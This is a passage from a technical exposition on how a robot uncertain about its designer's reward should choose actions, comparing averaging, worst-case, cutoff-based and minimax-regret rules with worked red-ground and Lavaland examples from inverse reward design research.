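Comparable units are hard to get because the robot can't use a proxy to separate the size of the designer's rewards from β, the designer's reliability. If every reward under hypothesis 2 doubles, the shortcut's average falls to 3.4 and the detour's rises to 6.28, so the averaging robot switches from the shortcut to the detour. Risk-averse rules have the same problem with units, so this weakens the case for averaging without strengthening the case for them.

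### Why the average can mislead

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and their estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so on average the chooser expects 0.85 and gets zero. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54.

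Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), which reproduce these figures, give a short proof. Let C be the chosen option and B the truly best one. C's estimate is at least as high as B's, and C's true value is no higher than B's. C is therefore overestimated by at least as much as B, and B's overestimate averages zero.

A planner searches through thousands of trajectories, which gives it many chances to find one whose reward it has overestimated. Trajectories that share cells also share errors, which reduces this effect. If two estimates always have the same error, choosing the higher one causes no disappointment on average.

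The curse alone doesn't justify worst-case planning. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which is to put a prior on the true values and rank the options by their posterior averages. A planner that averages over a correct posterior already does this, so it avoids the curse. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probabilities. Suppose someone choosing among the same ten worthless options believes that their true values vary with a standard deviation of 1, when they don't vary at all. The Bayesian correction for that belief halves every estimate, so the best option looks worth 0.77 instead of 1.54, and half of the disappointment remains.

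A posterior over rewards has errors of this kind wherever its prior is wrong, and the robot's limited sample of hypotheses adds more. The options with the noisiest estimates are the most likely to rank first by luck. Lowering the scores of uncertain options therefore corrects in the right direction, even if nobody knows how large the correction should be.

The prior matters most for terrain that the training environment lacked, because the robot has no other information about it. Suppose the prior for each weight is centred on zero. The average weight on lava is then zero both before and after the inference. If the inference puts the weight on grass near the −0.2 that the designer wrote, a robot that plans with the average weights will prefer lava to grass, because it has evidence that grass is bad and no evidence about lava.

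Bajgar and colleagues built a small grid that isolates this situation. The learner knows the reward of every tile but one, for which its prior has an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It sees a single demonstration, which would make sense whether or not the unknown tile is worth crossing. A learner that maximises average reward crosses the tile, because it values crossing at 8.0 and going round at 5.2. When the researchers instead scored rewards by their average minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and the learner went round. The first learner's choice to cross depends heavily on the prior average of −1, which the researchers set by hand.

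Some theorists conclude that a number like this should not be included in an average. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) separates ordinary probabilistic uncertainty from *Knightian* uncertainty, which an agent can't credibly express as a probability. In infra-Bayesianism, the framework it uses, an agent can hold a set of admissible evaluations without weighting them, and it judges each policy by the lowest value that any of them gives it. The argument is that if the agent's model class may be wrong, maximising average value under the posterior may be a mistake. This is the most principled defence of the worst-case rule, and it fits unseen terrain well. But somebody then has to decide which evaluations are admissible, which is also difficult.

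The simple argument for the average also leaves out losses that nobody can undo. Suppose the robot at the red ground can wait a day for the designer's answer, at a cost of 1. It would then take the shortcut under hypothesis 1, take the detour under hypothesis 2 and stay put under hypothesis 3, for an average of

0.90 × 10 + 0.09 × 6 + 0.01 × 0 − 1 = 8.54.

That beats the shortcut's 6.1, so a robot that maximises the average will wait. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* proves a general version. If the agent has a fixed chance of learning the true reward at every step, its best plan balances average reward against its ability to do well later under whichever reward turns out to be right. Destroying something valuable reduces that ability. A planner that takes later corrections into account will therefore be cautious even if it is not risk-averse. A worst-case planner with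 no model of correction will often avoid the same irreversible acts, but it will also avoid minor, reversible mistakes.

### Minimising once or at every step

The planner in *Inverse Reward Design* appears only in the appendix, where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it a simple approach and leave a comparison of risk-averse methods to future work. The robot draws a set of weight lists w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and looks for the trajectory with the best worst case. It can take the worst case in two ways. The *trajectory-wide* version finds the single sample that is least favourable to the whole trajectory:

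choose ξ to maximise minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ).

The *per-step* version finds the least favourable sample separately for each state s the trajectory visits:

choose ξ to maximise Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ).

Suppose a path crosses one red cell and one blue cell. One sample gives red −5 and blue +1, and the other gives red +1 and blue −5. The path earns −4 under either sample, so its trajectory-wide score is −4. Its per-step score is −10, a total that neither sample gives, because the red reward comes from the first sample and the blue reward from the second. The per-step score can never be higher than the trajectory-wide score, since at each step the lowest reward is no higher than the reward under any one sample.

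The per-step version is easier to compute. The robot works out the lowest reward of every cell once, then uses a standard planner on the resulting reward function. Like the averaging planner, it plans with a single reward function, but a pessimistic one. The trajectory-wide score can't be split into rewards for individual states, so standard planners can't handle it. For that version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to a linear programming method from earlier work on learning from demonstrations.

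*Inverse Reward Design* compared the versions of worst-case planning before its main experiment and found per-step minimisation "substantially more robust". The paper attributes this to per-step minimisation making up for a poor set of samples. The trajectory-wide version accounts for the full danger only if a single sample is pessimistic about every kind of cell at once, whereas the per-step version needs only one pessimistic sample for each kind.

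A made-up example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a path crosses three unfamiliar kinds of ground, each posterior sample has an independent 10 percent chance of giving each kind a low reward, and the robot draws 20 samples. The chance that at least one sample gives a particular kind a low reward is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent, so the per-step version penalizes all three kinds about 68 percent of the time. The chance that at least one sample gives all three a low reward is 2 percent. On this explanation, the per-step version's advantage comes from crude inference, and it might be smaller for a robot with thousands of good samples.

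The number of samples also implicitly sets how cautious the robot is, because an extra sample can lower the minimum but never raise it. At the red ground, with staying put as the zero point, a robot that draws 20 hypotheses misses hypothesis 3 about 82 percent of the time. It takes the detour in 70 percent of cases and the shortcut in 12 percent, when it draws only hypothesis 1. In the other 18 percent, it draws hypothesis 3 and stays put. With 500 samples and no change in what the designer wants, it draws hypothesis 3 more than 99 percent of the time and stays put.

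Lower scores don't always lead to safer behaviour. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) gives an example that uses crash probabilities instead of rewards. An agent can pass close to a hazard or take a long detour over ground it has crossed many times without trouble. Its worst-case estimate of the crash probability is only about 0.0019 for each cell of the detour, but this accumulates to 0.046 over 25 cells. The agent prefers the detour only if it has sampled those cells often enough. Per-step pessimism about rewards adds up in the same way, so an agent can choose a short, dubious route over a long, nearly certain one.

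The planner in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) follows the 2017 design in working either per state or per trajectory. It takes either the minimum over the sampled rewards or their average minus a multiple of the variance.

### Rewards have no natural zero

Even without sampling problems, a worst-case planner can fail because adding the same constant list φ₀ to the features of every trajectory can change how it ranks them. The shift changes each trajectory's average reward by the same amount, so an averaging robot behaves as before. But it adds w₁·φ₀ to every reward under the first hypothesis and w₂·φ₀ under the second. If these amounts differ, a different hypothesis may become the worst one for some trajectories, which can change the worst-case ranking.

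Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a choice between two actions. Suppose the left action has features (1, 0) and the right action has features (0, 1). Hypothesis P has weights (5, 2), hypothesis Q has weights (1, 3), and they are equally likely.

| Zero point | Left under P, Q | Right under P, Q | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features as written | 5, 1 | 2, 3 | Right |
| Right action set to zero | 3, −2 | 0, 0 | Right |
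| Left action set to zero | 0, 0 | −3, 2 | Left |

The average favours the left action by 0.5 in every row. The worst-case rule's choice changes with the zero point. Whenever one action's features are all zero, the rule picks that action unless the other is better under every hypothesis. The zero point of a feature encoding is usually arbitrary, so an engineer who measures temperature in Celsius could get a robot that behaves differently from that of an engineer who uses Fahrenheit, even after both rescale their weights to match.

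The evidence can't determine where to set zero on each hypothesis's reward scale. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same list of constants to every feature vector in the training environment leaves their posterior unchanged. A designer who compares proxies by their results reveals only differences in reward between behaviours. Those differences are enough for averaging, but the worst-case rule compares reward under one hypothesis with reward under another, so it also requires a way to match levels of reward under P to levels under Q.

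The planner therefore subtracts a reference value cᵢ from every reward under hypothesis i. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three.

When the initial state is the reference point, its reward becomes zero under every hypothesis. If the hypotheses disagree strongly about every other state, the robot tries to stay where it is.

The training features, φ̃, can serve as the reference point. They are the average feature counts that the proxy would have produced in training, and a trajectory ξ then scores minᵢ wᵢ·(φ(ξ) − φ̃). A robot that is uncertain about the reward therefore tries to reproduce the mix of terrain it would have met in training.

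*The log normaliser.* Here cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ, where the integral is over all trajectories. This is a smoothed version of the highest reward available under hypothesis i. Subtracting it turns a trajectory's reward into the log of its probability under the maximum-entropy model that the inference already uses. The rule then favours trajectories that compare well with the alternatives under every hypothesis, and a hypothesis that assigns low reward to every trajectory no longer lowers all the scores.

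The choice can decide what the robot does. These are the worst-case scores at the red ground if the robot considers all three hypotheses, the three options are the only trajectories, and its training runs looked like the detour:

| Reference | Stay | Detour | Shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 0 | −20 | −30 | Stay |
| Training features | −6 | 0 | −36 | Detour |
| Log normaliser | −10.0 | −20.0 | −36.0 | Stay |

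With the training features as the reference, hypothesis 3 no longer counts against the detour, because it penalizes the training runs just as heavily. This reference did best in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' comparison. They attribute this to the similarity of their training and test maps, so that even when there was a new kind of cell, the robot could usually find a path like the ones it knew. They expect the right choice of reference to vary with the situation. Where no such path exists, a robot that tries to match its training features has no obviously sensible default, whereas staying put is usually possible.

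Brown and colleagues found a similar effect when a robot learns from a demonstration. Their grid has white and red cells of unknown cost, and the demonstrator reaches the exit over white cells only. From some starting positions, the demonstration gives no guidance and the shortest way out crosses red. The policy that is best on average takes that route. They then computed policies that perform as well as possible in the worst 5 percent of the posterior, measuring performance in two ways. When the measure is total reward, the cautious policy still crosses a red cell, because some hypotheses make white cells costly too and a quick exit limits that cost. When the measure is the margin over the demonstrator, the policy avoids red completely. A high cost for white cells now lowers the demonstrator's total as well, so the main remaining risk is that red is much worse than white.

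Such a robot doesn't have to copy the demonstrator everywhere. Javed and colleagues point out that where the posterior leaves little doubt that some states are good or bad, the robot can visit the good ones more and the bad ones less than the demonstrator did. It falls back on imitation where the posterior leaves more doubt. The approach depends on having a demonstrator, or a set of training runs, worth falling back on.

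### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inference and planning together in Lavaland, the grid world of Alice's robot. The robot moves in four directions over four kinds of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. The intended reward is for reaching the target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. Training maps are 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. Test maps are 5 percent lava, with dirt and grass in the same ratio as in training. The layouts are random, but maps where neighbouring cells match are more likely, so terrain tends to form patches.

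The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot touches lava on the test map. They ran both approximations of the posterior and compared the results with those of a robot that takes the proxy literally.

Two of the four conditions gave the robot *indicator features*, which directly encode each cell's terrain type. One tested side effects, and the other tested reward hacking with the two sensors, each of which supplied three features. In both conditions, the researchers picked the proxy at random.

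The other two conditions hid the terrain type. The robot saw 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre and spread depended on the terrain. No feature indicated lava, and Alice had forgotten that lava might exist. She had rewards in mind for target, dirt and grass, and turned them into a proxy reward differently in each condition. In the *raw observation* condition, she collected 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains and fitted a linear function from the 50 numbers to the rewards. In the *classifier* condition, she trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigned a reward to each label.

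With indicator features, the robot that used inverse reward design avoided lava far more reliably than the robot that took its reward function literally, in both the side-effect and the reward-hacking conditions. The pattern was essentially the same with raw observations, which is the most impressive result of the four. Three familiar terrains are not enough to determine the weights on 50 numbers, so the posterior includes reward functions that penalise lava even though no one defined a feature for it. Worst-case planning needs only a few of these functions among its samples to avoid lava.

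The classifier condition was much harder for every method. The classifier has no label for lava, so it must call each lava cell dirt, grass or target. One lava cell labelled "target" is enough to attract a robot that takes the proxy literally. If a 100-cell map has five lava cells and the classifier gives each one of its three labels at random, with equal probability, at least one is labelled "target" 87 percent of the time. The inference is also harder, because the proxy now depends on the labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers, while the reward hypotheses are still linear in those numbers. The robot has to find a linear reward that reproduces the proxy's behaviour and also work out how uncertain that reward is. The first task is easy when the proxy is itself linear in the raw numbers.

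The experiments are incomplete evidence for worst-case planning in particular. The literal robot differs from the cautious one in two ways, since it neither infers a posterior nor plans pessimistically. The experiments don't include a robot that infers the posterior and maximises the average reward, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from risk aversion. The arithmetic above suggests that a good part did, because with a prior centred on zero, a robot that maximises the average would treat lava as neutral.

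The measure also counts only contact with lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score. Reaching the target isn't part of the measure, so the results don't show how much the caution reduced useful work. The researchers also chose the planner by trying combinations of settings on the two indicator conditions, which should slightly inflate the results for those conditions, for the reason Smith and Winkler gave. The raw-observation result doesn't have that problem.

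### The pot of gold

The main limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the robot avoids unforeseen good things, "like a giant pot of gold", as well as unforeseen bad things such as lava. Both are new features with unconstrained weights, and the worst-case rule depends only on the lower end of each range. Suppose an unfamiliar cell is worth +50 with probability 0.95 and −1 with probability 0.05, relative to staying put. Its average value is 47.45, but the robot avoids it because its worst case is −1.

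The pessimism is easy to defend when the unfamiliar thing may be lava and missing some gold would do little harm, but harder to defend for the vacuuming robot, which has little at risk. Brown and colleagues use the example of avoiding new red flooring in case it is lava to illustrate treating the world as completely adversarial. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot to do better by going back to the designer with questions, but they don't propose a better way to aggregate the rewards.

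## When some hypothesis forbids every action

Besides making a robot pass up a pot of gold, the worst-case rule can stop it from running its errands, because a broad set of reward hypotheses is likely to include one that rates any useful action as harmful.

### The argument for paralysis

The argument has three premises:

1. For every departure from the status quo, at least one reward hypothesis in the set rates it below the status quo.
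2. Every hypothesis gives the status quo a reward of zero.
3. The agent scores each option by its lowest reward under any hypothesis, and takes the option with the highest score.

Every departure from the status quo then scores below zero, while the status quo scores zero, so the agent does nothing. At the red ground, the worst cases are −30 for the shortcut, −20 for the detour and 0 for staying put, so the robot stays put.

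In that example, one hypothesis counts against both routes, but the agent can get stuck even if no single hypothesis counts against every action. Suppose the set contains a utility function v and its opposite, −v. Any policy that raises the expected value of v, compared with shutting down, lowers that of −v by the same amount, and vice versa. Every such policy therefore scores below zero under one of the two, and the agent may be left with nothing to do except shut down. In return, the rule guarantees that the agent's behavior has at least as high an expected utility as an immediate shutdown, under every utility function in the set. This guarantee appeals to people who want AI systems with little impact.

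Inverse reward design produces such pairs wherever the training environment was uninformative. If the prior for the weight on lava is a bell curve centred on zero, weights of +5 and −5 are equally likely before and after the inference. Suppose a path earns g from familiar features and contains an amount k of an unfamiliar feature with weight w. Its total reward is g + kw, which is negative whenever w is below −g/k. A bell curve has no lower limit, so some weights meet this condition however large g is and however small k is. If the robot considers the full range of weights, the worst-case rule forbids every path that contains any amount of an unfamiliar feature.

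A narrower set of hypotheses would avoid the problem, but it might leave out the designer's true values. In the exchange about Goodhart's law, Armstrong proposed making the set large enough to include those values, whatever they turn out to be. A set that broad will also include, for any action, hypotheses under which that action is harmful.

### Why better inference makes it worse

As the red-ground example showed, the planner that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used becomes more cautious as it draws more posterior samples. Giving the robot more computing power to draw samples therefore makes it more cautious, even though it has learned nothing new about the ground or the designer.

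With enough samples, the evidence stops affecting the plan. The likelihood in inverse reward design is an exponential divided by a sum of exponentials, so it is never zero. A proxy can make a hypothesis improbable but can't rule it out, so the worst case over all possible hypotheses is the same before and after the inference. The inference helps the 2017 planner only because a small sample usually misses the improbable hypotheses.

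Economists and philosophers had argued over this feature of the rule long before anyone applied it to robots. John Rawls had proposed that people choosing the basic institutions of their society, without knowing their own place in it, would judge each arrangement by how its worst-off member fares. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied with the case of a New Yorker who has two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that starts the next day, so taking it means flying there. Because the flight could end in a fatal crash, the worst-case rule picks New York, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is. Someone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

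Harsanyi argues that the rule violates a continuity requirement, because it makes behaviour depend entirely on an unlikely bad outcome, "regardless of how little probability" a person assigns to it. If the probability that all movement is harmful fell from one in a hundred to one in a billion, the robot would still stay put, and it would take the detour only if the probability fell to zero.

Harsanyi grants that the worst-case rule sometimes gives reasonable advice, but only when the option it picks has an average value at or near the highest available. The red-ground example fits this claim. With all three hypotheses, the rule picks an option that averages 0, when the shortcut averages 6.1. Without hypothesis 3, it picks the detour, which averages 6 against the shortcut's 6.4. But this test requires averages we can trust, and we have no records of what designers think of red ground to base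 them on, as we do for airline accidents. The lack of records weakens the case for averaging, but it doesn't justify treating a one-in-ten possibility and a one-in-a-billion possibility alike.

### Doing nothing can also do harm

Staying put looks safe at the red ground partly because the table defines its reward as zero. Suppose we add a fourth hypothesis, under which leaving the errand undone is a disaster and both routes are worth +40 relative to staying put. The worst cases are still 0, −20 and −30, so the robot still stays put. The harm of inaction appears in the table only as a large benefit from acting, which doesn't affect a rule that uses only the lowest number for each option.

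Writing the same disaster as a loss changes the result. If an unfinished errand counts as −40 and a finished one as 0, the worst cases become −40 for staying, −20 for the detour and −30 for the shortcut, and the robot takes the detour. Every option now scores below zero under some hypothesis, so a stricter rule that excluded such options would permit nothing. The worst-case rule still gives an answer, but that answer depends on which hypothesis has the largest loss.

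*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes a similar argument about regulation. The strong precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and requires regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein calls it "literally paralyzing", because regulating, not regulating and everything in between all create some risk to health or the environment. An essay for the Cato Institute adds that the strong version, unlike the weak one, isn't limited to threats of serious or irreversible damage. The worst-case rule with staying put as the reference point has no such limit either, since even a possible loss of 0.1 rules out a route.

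Sachs answers in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that the principle allows some risk and takes trade-offs into account. It shifts the burden of proof, so that firms have to research the dangers of their products before any harm occurs. The robot would likewise stay off red ground until someone shows that it is harmless, but keep using known ground, so it would take the detour. The worst-case rule doesn't distinguish between new and known ground in this way, and hypothesis 3 counts against both kinds.

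Armstrong's research plan *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* gives two examples that call for different amounts of interference. In one, a conveyor belt carries a sushi roll to the person who ordered it, and the agent should leave it alone. In the other, the belt carries a vase that will smash unless the agent takes it off. An agent told only to stay close to what would have happened without it has no reason to save the vase. If it is rewarded for taking the vase off the belt, it may then put the vase back to cancel its impact. Armstrong argues that no formula based on distance from a baseline can distinguish the two cases, because the difference is in what people want.

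### Dropping implausible hypotheses

The simplest repair is to ignore hypotheses that are too improbable. Without hypothesis 3, the worst cases at the red ground are +6 for the detour, 0 for staying put and −30 for the shortcut, so the robot takes the detour.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, turn this idea into a complete design for an idealised agent. They note that Gaskett had found in 2003 experiments that planning for the very worst outcome did more harm than good. Their agent is uncertain about *world-models*, each of which predicts both what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive. It ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps them, starting from the top, until their total probability exceeds a chosen share β. (This β has nothing to do with the β that measures a designer's reliability.) The agent then picks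 the policy with the best worst case among the models it has kept. The same procedure at the red ground gives:

| β | Hypotheses kept | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.90 | 1 | Shortcut |
| From 0.90 to just under 0.99 | 1 and 2 | Detour |
| 0.99 or higher | 1, 2 and 3 | Stay |

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has never happened before. For any such event E, their set of models includes a copy of the true model that makes identical predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Zero is the lowest reward possible on their scale. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the copy from the original, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value, c. If β is high enough to keep the copy in the set, any policy that causes E has a worst case of zero. The probability that the agent never causes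 E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a 99 percent guarantee requires a β of 0.99999. If the agent first watches someone else act for long enough to raise w to 0.5, a β of 0.9995 is enough.

The theorem covers catastrophes that nobody knows how to describe, and also harmless novelties, such as opening a door for the first time. It relies on the first premise of the paralysis argument, since for every new event there is a model under which that event is terrible. The agent avoids paralysis by handing the decision to a mentor, a human or a policy known to be safe, whenever every option has a worst case of zero. If the mentor opens the door and a normal reward follows, the model that predicted zero is refuted. Cohen and Hutter show that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the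 mentor's, while the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives one half, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

These guarantees don't carry over to a robot that infers its reward from a proxy. Cohen and Hutter's agent receives rewards and can check its models against them, but the robot never observes the intended reward, so its experience can't rule out the hypothesis that all movement is harmful. The robot can use the cutoff, but it needs another source of evidence against overly pessimistic hypotheses.

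Armstrong argues in *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* that there is no principled way to choose β, or the corresponding parameter of a quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random from its top-ranked actions. One extreme gives an ordinary maximiser and the other a totally conservative agent, but the behaviour in between is unknown. The results may be disastrous in one possible world unless the parameter stays above a certain level, and poor in another unless it stays below a lower level. Nobody can tell which world applies without knowing the true values the agent should serve. Armstrong's example is an agent that finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. How cautious it should be about pressing the button depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one.

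Cohen and Hutter suggest an informal interpretation of β. An agent that is 99 percent pessimistic should usually act on a pattern if the evidence makes the agent at least 99 percent certain that the pattern is real. That makes β easier to understand, but it doesn't settle how certain the agent should have to be. The required certainty ought to depend on the stakes, but the cutoff excludes a hypothesis with a probability of 0.5 percent whether it predicts a scratch or an explosion.

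The red-ground example works well because the sensible hypothesis, that red ground is destructive, is nine times as probable as the absurd one, that all movement is harmful. Suppose the probabilities were instead 98.5 percent for ordinary ground, 0.5 percent for destructive ground and 1 percent for all movement being harmful. The robot would then take the shortcut at any β below 0.985 and stay put at any higher value, so no cutoff would make it take the detour.

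The result also depends on how finely we divide the hypotheses. Suppose we replace hypothesis 2 with 18 versions that differ slightly in how destructive the crossing is, each with a probability of 0.5 percent. Their probabilities still add up to 9 percent, but each version now ranks below hypothesis 3. At a β of 0.95, the robot now keeps hypothesis 3 and stays put, whereas before the split it took the detour. Percentile rules don't have this flaw because they add up probability by outcome rather than by hypothesis.

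### Measuring against behaviour known to be good

Another fix keeps every hypothesis but changes the reference point. As the comparison of reference points showed, a robot takes the detour if it measures every option against training runs that resemble the detour. The paralysis argument still applies, so the robot still falls back on the reference point, but doing so now completes the errand.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, show what this choice guarantees. Their agent watches an expert whose reward function it doesn't know. If μ(ψ) lists the total of each feature under policy ψ, and μ_E lists the expert's totals, the agent looks for the policy that achieves

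v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ].

The formula describes a game in which the agent picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward weights under which that policy does worst relative to the expert's. Syed and Schapire prove that v* is never negative. If the opponent had to choose first, the agent could answer with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. Von Neumann proved that the order of play doesn't change the value of such a game when the agent may randomise among policies. Apart from small errors due to limited data and computation, the resulting policy is therefore at least as good as the expert's under every reward function in the set, including the true one if it is there.

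An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng matched the expert's feature totals, so the apprentice performed about as well as the expert, even when the expert did badly. Syed and Schapire's agent can do much better than the expert because they assume it is known whether each feature is good or bad. All weights are then zero or positive, and they add up to 1. Suppose the expert scores 0.4 on each of two good features, and another policy scores 0.6 and 0.5. The other policy beats the expert by at least 0.1 whatever the weights are.

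This advantage disappears if nobody knows the signs. Syed and Schapire handle that case by adding a negated copy of every feature. The opponent can then put all the weight on the negative of the first feature, which turns the new policy's gain of 0.2 into a loss of 0.2. Any departure from the expert's totals is now a loss under some reward function, so only a policy that matches them exactly has a worst case of zero. Because the set again contains both v and −v, an agent whose reference point is shutting down has nothing to do, while one whose reference point is an expert copies the expert. Copying is far more useful, but it rules out improvement. Inverse reward design is usually closer to this case, because a designer who forgot about lava hasn't supplied a sign for it.

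The reference behaviour doesn't have to be available in the new environment. If a flood closes the detour, the robot can still compare its other options with it. Staying put then has the best worst case, at −6 compared with −36 for the shortcut. This seems a sensible fallback, and the robot no longer stays put when the safe detour is open.

But familiar behaviour can include things nobody wanted. Armstrong's research plan mentions an AI surgeon that might hurt its patients to keep their pain after the operation at the usual level. Under the plan, the agent would learn acceptable behaviour by observing what typically happens in many similar environments. Armstrong expects the first version to be "far too conservative". The next step would be to make it less conservative while keeping as much of the protection against side effects as possible, though the plan doesn't describe a method.

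### Minimising the largest regret

Both of the previous rules need somebody to choose a cutoff or a reference point. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use a criterion that needs neither. The *regret* of an option under a hypothesis is the amount by which it falls short of the best available option under the same hypothesis. The agent finds each option's largest regret and picks the option for which this figure is smallest. For a policy f, a set of policies F and a set of reward functions R, it solves

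min over f in F of max over r in R of [ (highest reward any policy earns under r) − (reward f earns under r) ].

The regrets at the red ground are:

| Reward hypothesis | Stay | Detour | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red ground is ordinary ground | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 2. Crossing red ground is destructive | 6 | 0 | 36 |
| 3. Any movement is harmful | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Largest regret | 10 | 20 | 36 |
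| Largest regret without hypothesis 3 | 10 | 4 | 36 |

The robot still stays put if it considers hypothesis 3, and it takes the detour if it doesn't, so regret doesn't solve the original problem. But it does remove two other causes of paralysis.

Adding the same number to every option's reward under a hypothesis leaves the regrets unchanged, so nobody has to choose a zero point. A hypothesis that rates every option at −1,000 has no influence on the choice, because no option does better than another. Regan and Boutilier emphasise that a policy is penalised under a reward function only if some other policy earns more under it.

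Regret also counts what the robot loses by doing nothing. Under the extra hypothesis that an unfinished errand is a disaster, staying put has a regret of 40 and both routes have a regret of 0. If we add this hypothesis to the other three, the largest regrets become 40 for staying put, 20 for the detour and 36 for the shortcut, so the robot takes the detour. Using regret also changes the robot's choice in the pot of gold example, where an unfamiliar cell is worth either +50 or −1. Avoiding the cell has a largest regret of 50 and entering it has a largest regret of 1, so the robot enters.

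The drawback is that a large possible gain can outweigh a large possible loss, however unlikely the gain is. Suppose an unfamiliar cell is worth −50 with 99 percent probability and +60 with 1 percent probability. The robot's regret could reach 60 if it avoids the cell but only 50 if it enters, so it enters, even though the cell's average value is −48.9. Harsanyi's complaint about improbable dangers therefore applies to improbable opportunities too, since ignoring probability can lead the robot to take too much risk as well as too little.

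An option that the robot doesn't take can also change its choice. Suppose the robot at the red ground could jump across a gorge, which would be worth +40 under hypothesis 1 and −100 under hypotheses 2 and 3. The jump raises the best reward available under hypothesis 1 from 10 to 40, and the largest regrets become 40 for staying put, 34 for the detour, 36 for the shortcut and 106 for the jump. The robot now takes the detour because its largest regret is the smallest. Without the gorge, it would have stayed put.

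Regan and Boutilier's formulation also lets the agent randomise. With the original three options and three hypotheses, the robot can cut its largest expected regret from 10 to about 7.4 by staying put 63 percent of the time, taking the detour 27 percent and the shortcut 10 percent. It then gets some errands done, but the shortcut takes it across ground that may be destructive.

Despite these drawbacks, the criterion limits how far the chosen policy can fall short. If the smallest achievable maximum regret is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ under any reward function in the set. At the red ground without hypothesis 3, a robot that takes the detour scores at most 4 points less than it could have.

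The calculation is harder than for the worst-case rule. A planner can't find the largest regret separately at each step, because the reward function could then change from one step to the next. Regan and Boutilier's exact method is practical only for small problems, but their approximation had an average error well under 10 percent. They compared the two criteria on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, in which the planner could ask questions about the rewards. The regret policies came much closer to the best policy under the true reward, partly because the best regret-based procedure asked more informative questions. After the first few questions, that procedure also achieved higher worst-case reward than the planners that maximised worst-case reward.

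### Choosing a plan before seeing the evidence

An agent can use evidence without a prior if it decides in advance how it will respond to each possible observation. Suppose one option is worth 5 under v₁ and 0 under v₂, a second is worth 0 under v₁ and 5 under v₂, and a compromise is worth 3 under both. The agent will see a signal that indicates the correct utility function three times out of four. If it waits for the signal and then applies the worst-case rule to the three options, it picks the compromise and gets 3. If it instead applies the rule to whole plans before seeing the signal, it chooses to follow the signal, because that plan has an expected value of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 under either utility function.

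At the red ground, the evidence is the proxy the designer wrote. In the original calculation, the likelihood of this proxy was 0.42 under hypotheses 1 and 2 and 0.02 under hypothesis 3. One possible plan is to take the detour if the designer writes this proxy and to stay put otherwise. Under hypothesis 3, the designer almost never writes it, so the plan's expected loss is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. The worst-case rule still rejects the plan, because its expected reward under that hypothesis, −0.4, is below zero.

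Minimax regret handles this case better. Suppose the robot would make the best choice after any other proxy, so that only its response to this one matters. Staying put then has a largest regret of 0.42 × 10 = 4.2. The detour has regrets of 1.68, 0 and 0.4 under the three hypotheses, so its largest is 1.68. The shortcut has a largest regret of 15.1. The robot therefore takes the detour without dropping hypothesis 3, and nobody has to supply a prior or a cutoff.

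This works only against hypotheses that the proxy makes unlikely. Suppose hypothesis 3 were instead that movement is harmful only in places that contain red ground. The training environment had no red ground, so a designer with those preferences would write the same proxy as anyone else, and its likelihood would be 0.42. The detour's largest regret would rise to 8.4, and the robot would stay put. Like the models in Cohen and Hutter's theorem, this hypothesis matches the alternatives on everything in the past and predicts disaster for anything new. A broad enough set of hypotheses contains one like this for every new environment. The proxy can't provide evidence against such a hypothesis, so only its low prior probability can justify leaving it out.

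### Putting the hypotheses on a common scale

Multiplying every reward under a hypothesis by ten doesn't change which option is best under it, but it can change how much that hypothesis influences the final choice. Suppose option A is worth 2 under hypothesis P and 9 under hypothesis Q, while option B is worth 4 and 3. The worst-case rule picks B, because B's lowest value is 3 and A's is 2. Measuring P in units a tenth as large changes its values to 20 for A and 40 for B. The rule then picks A, because A's lowest value is now 9 and B's is still 3.

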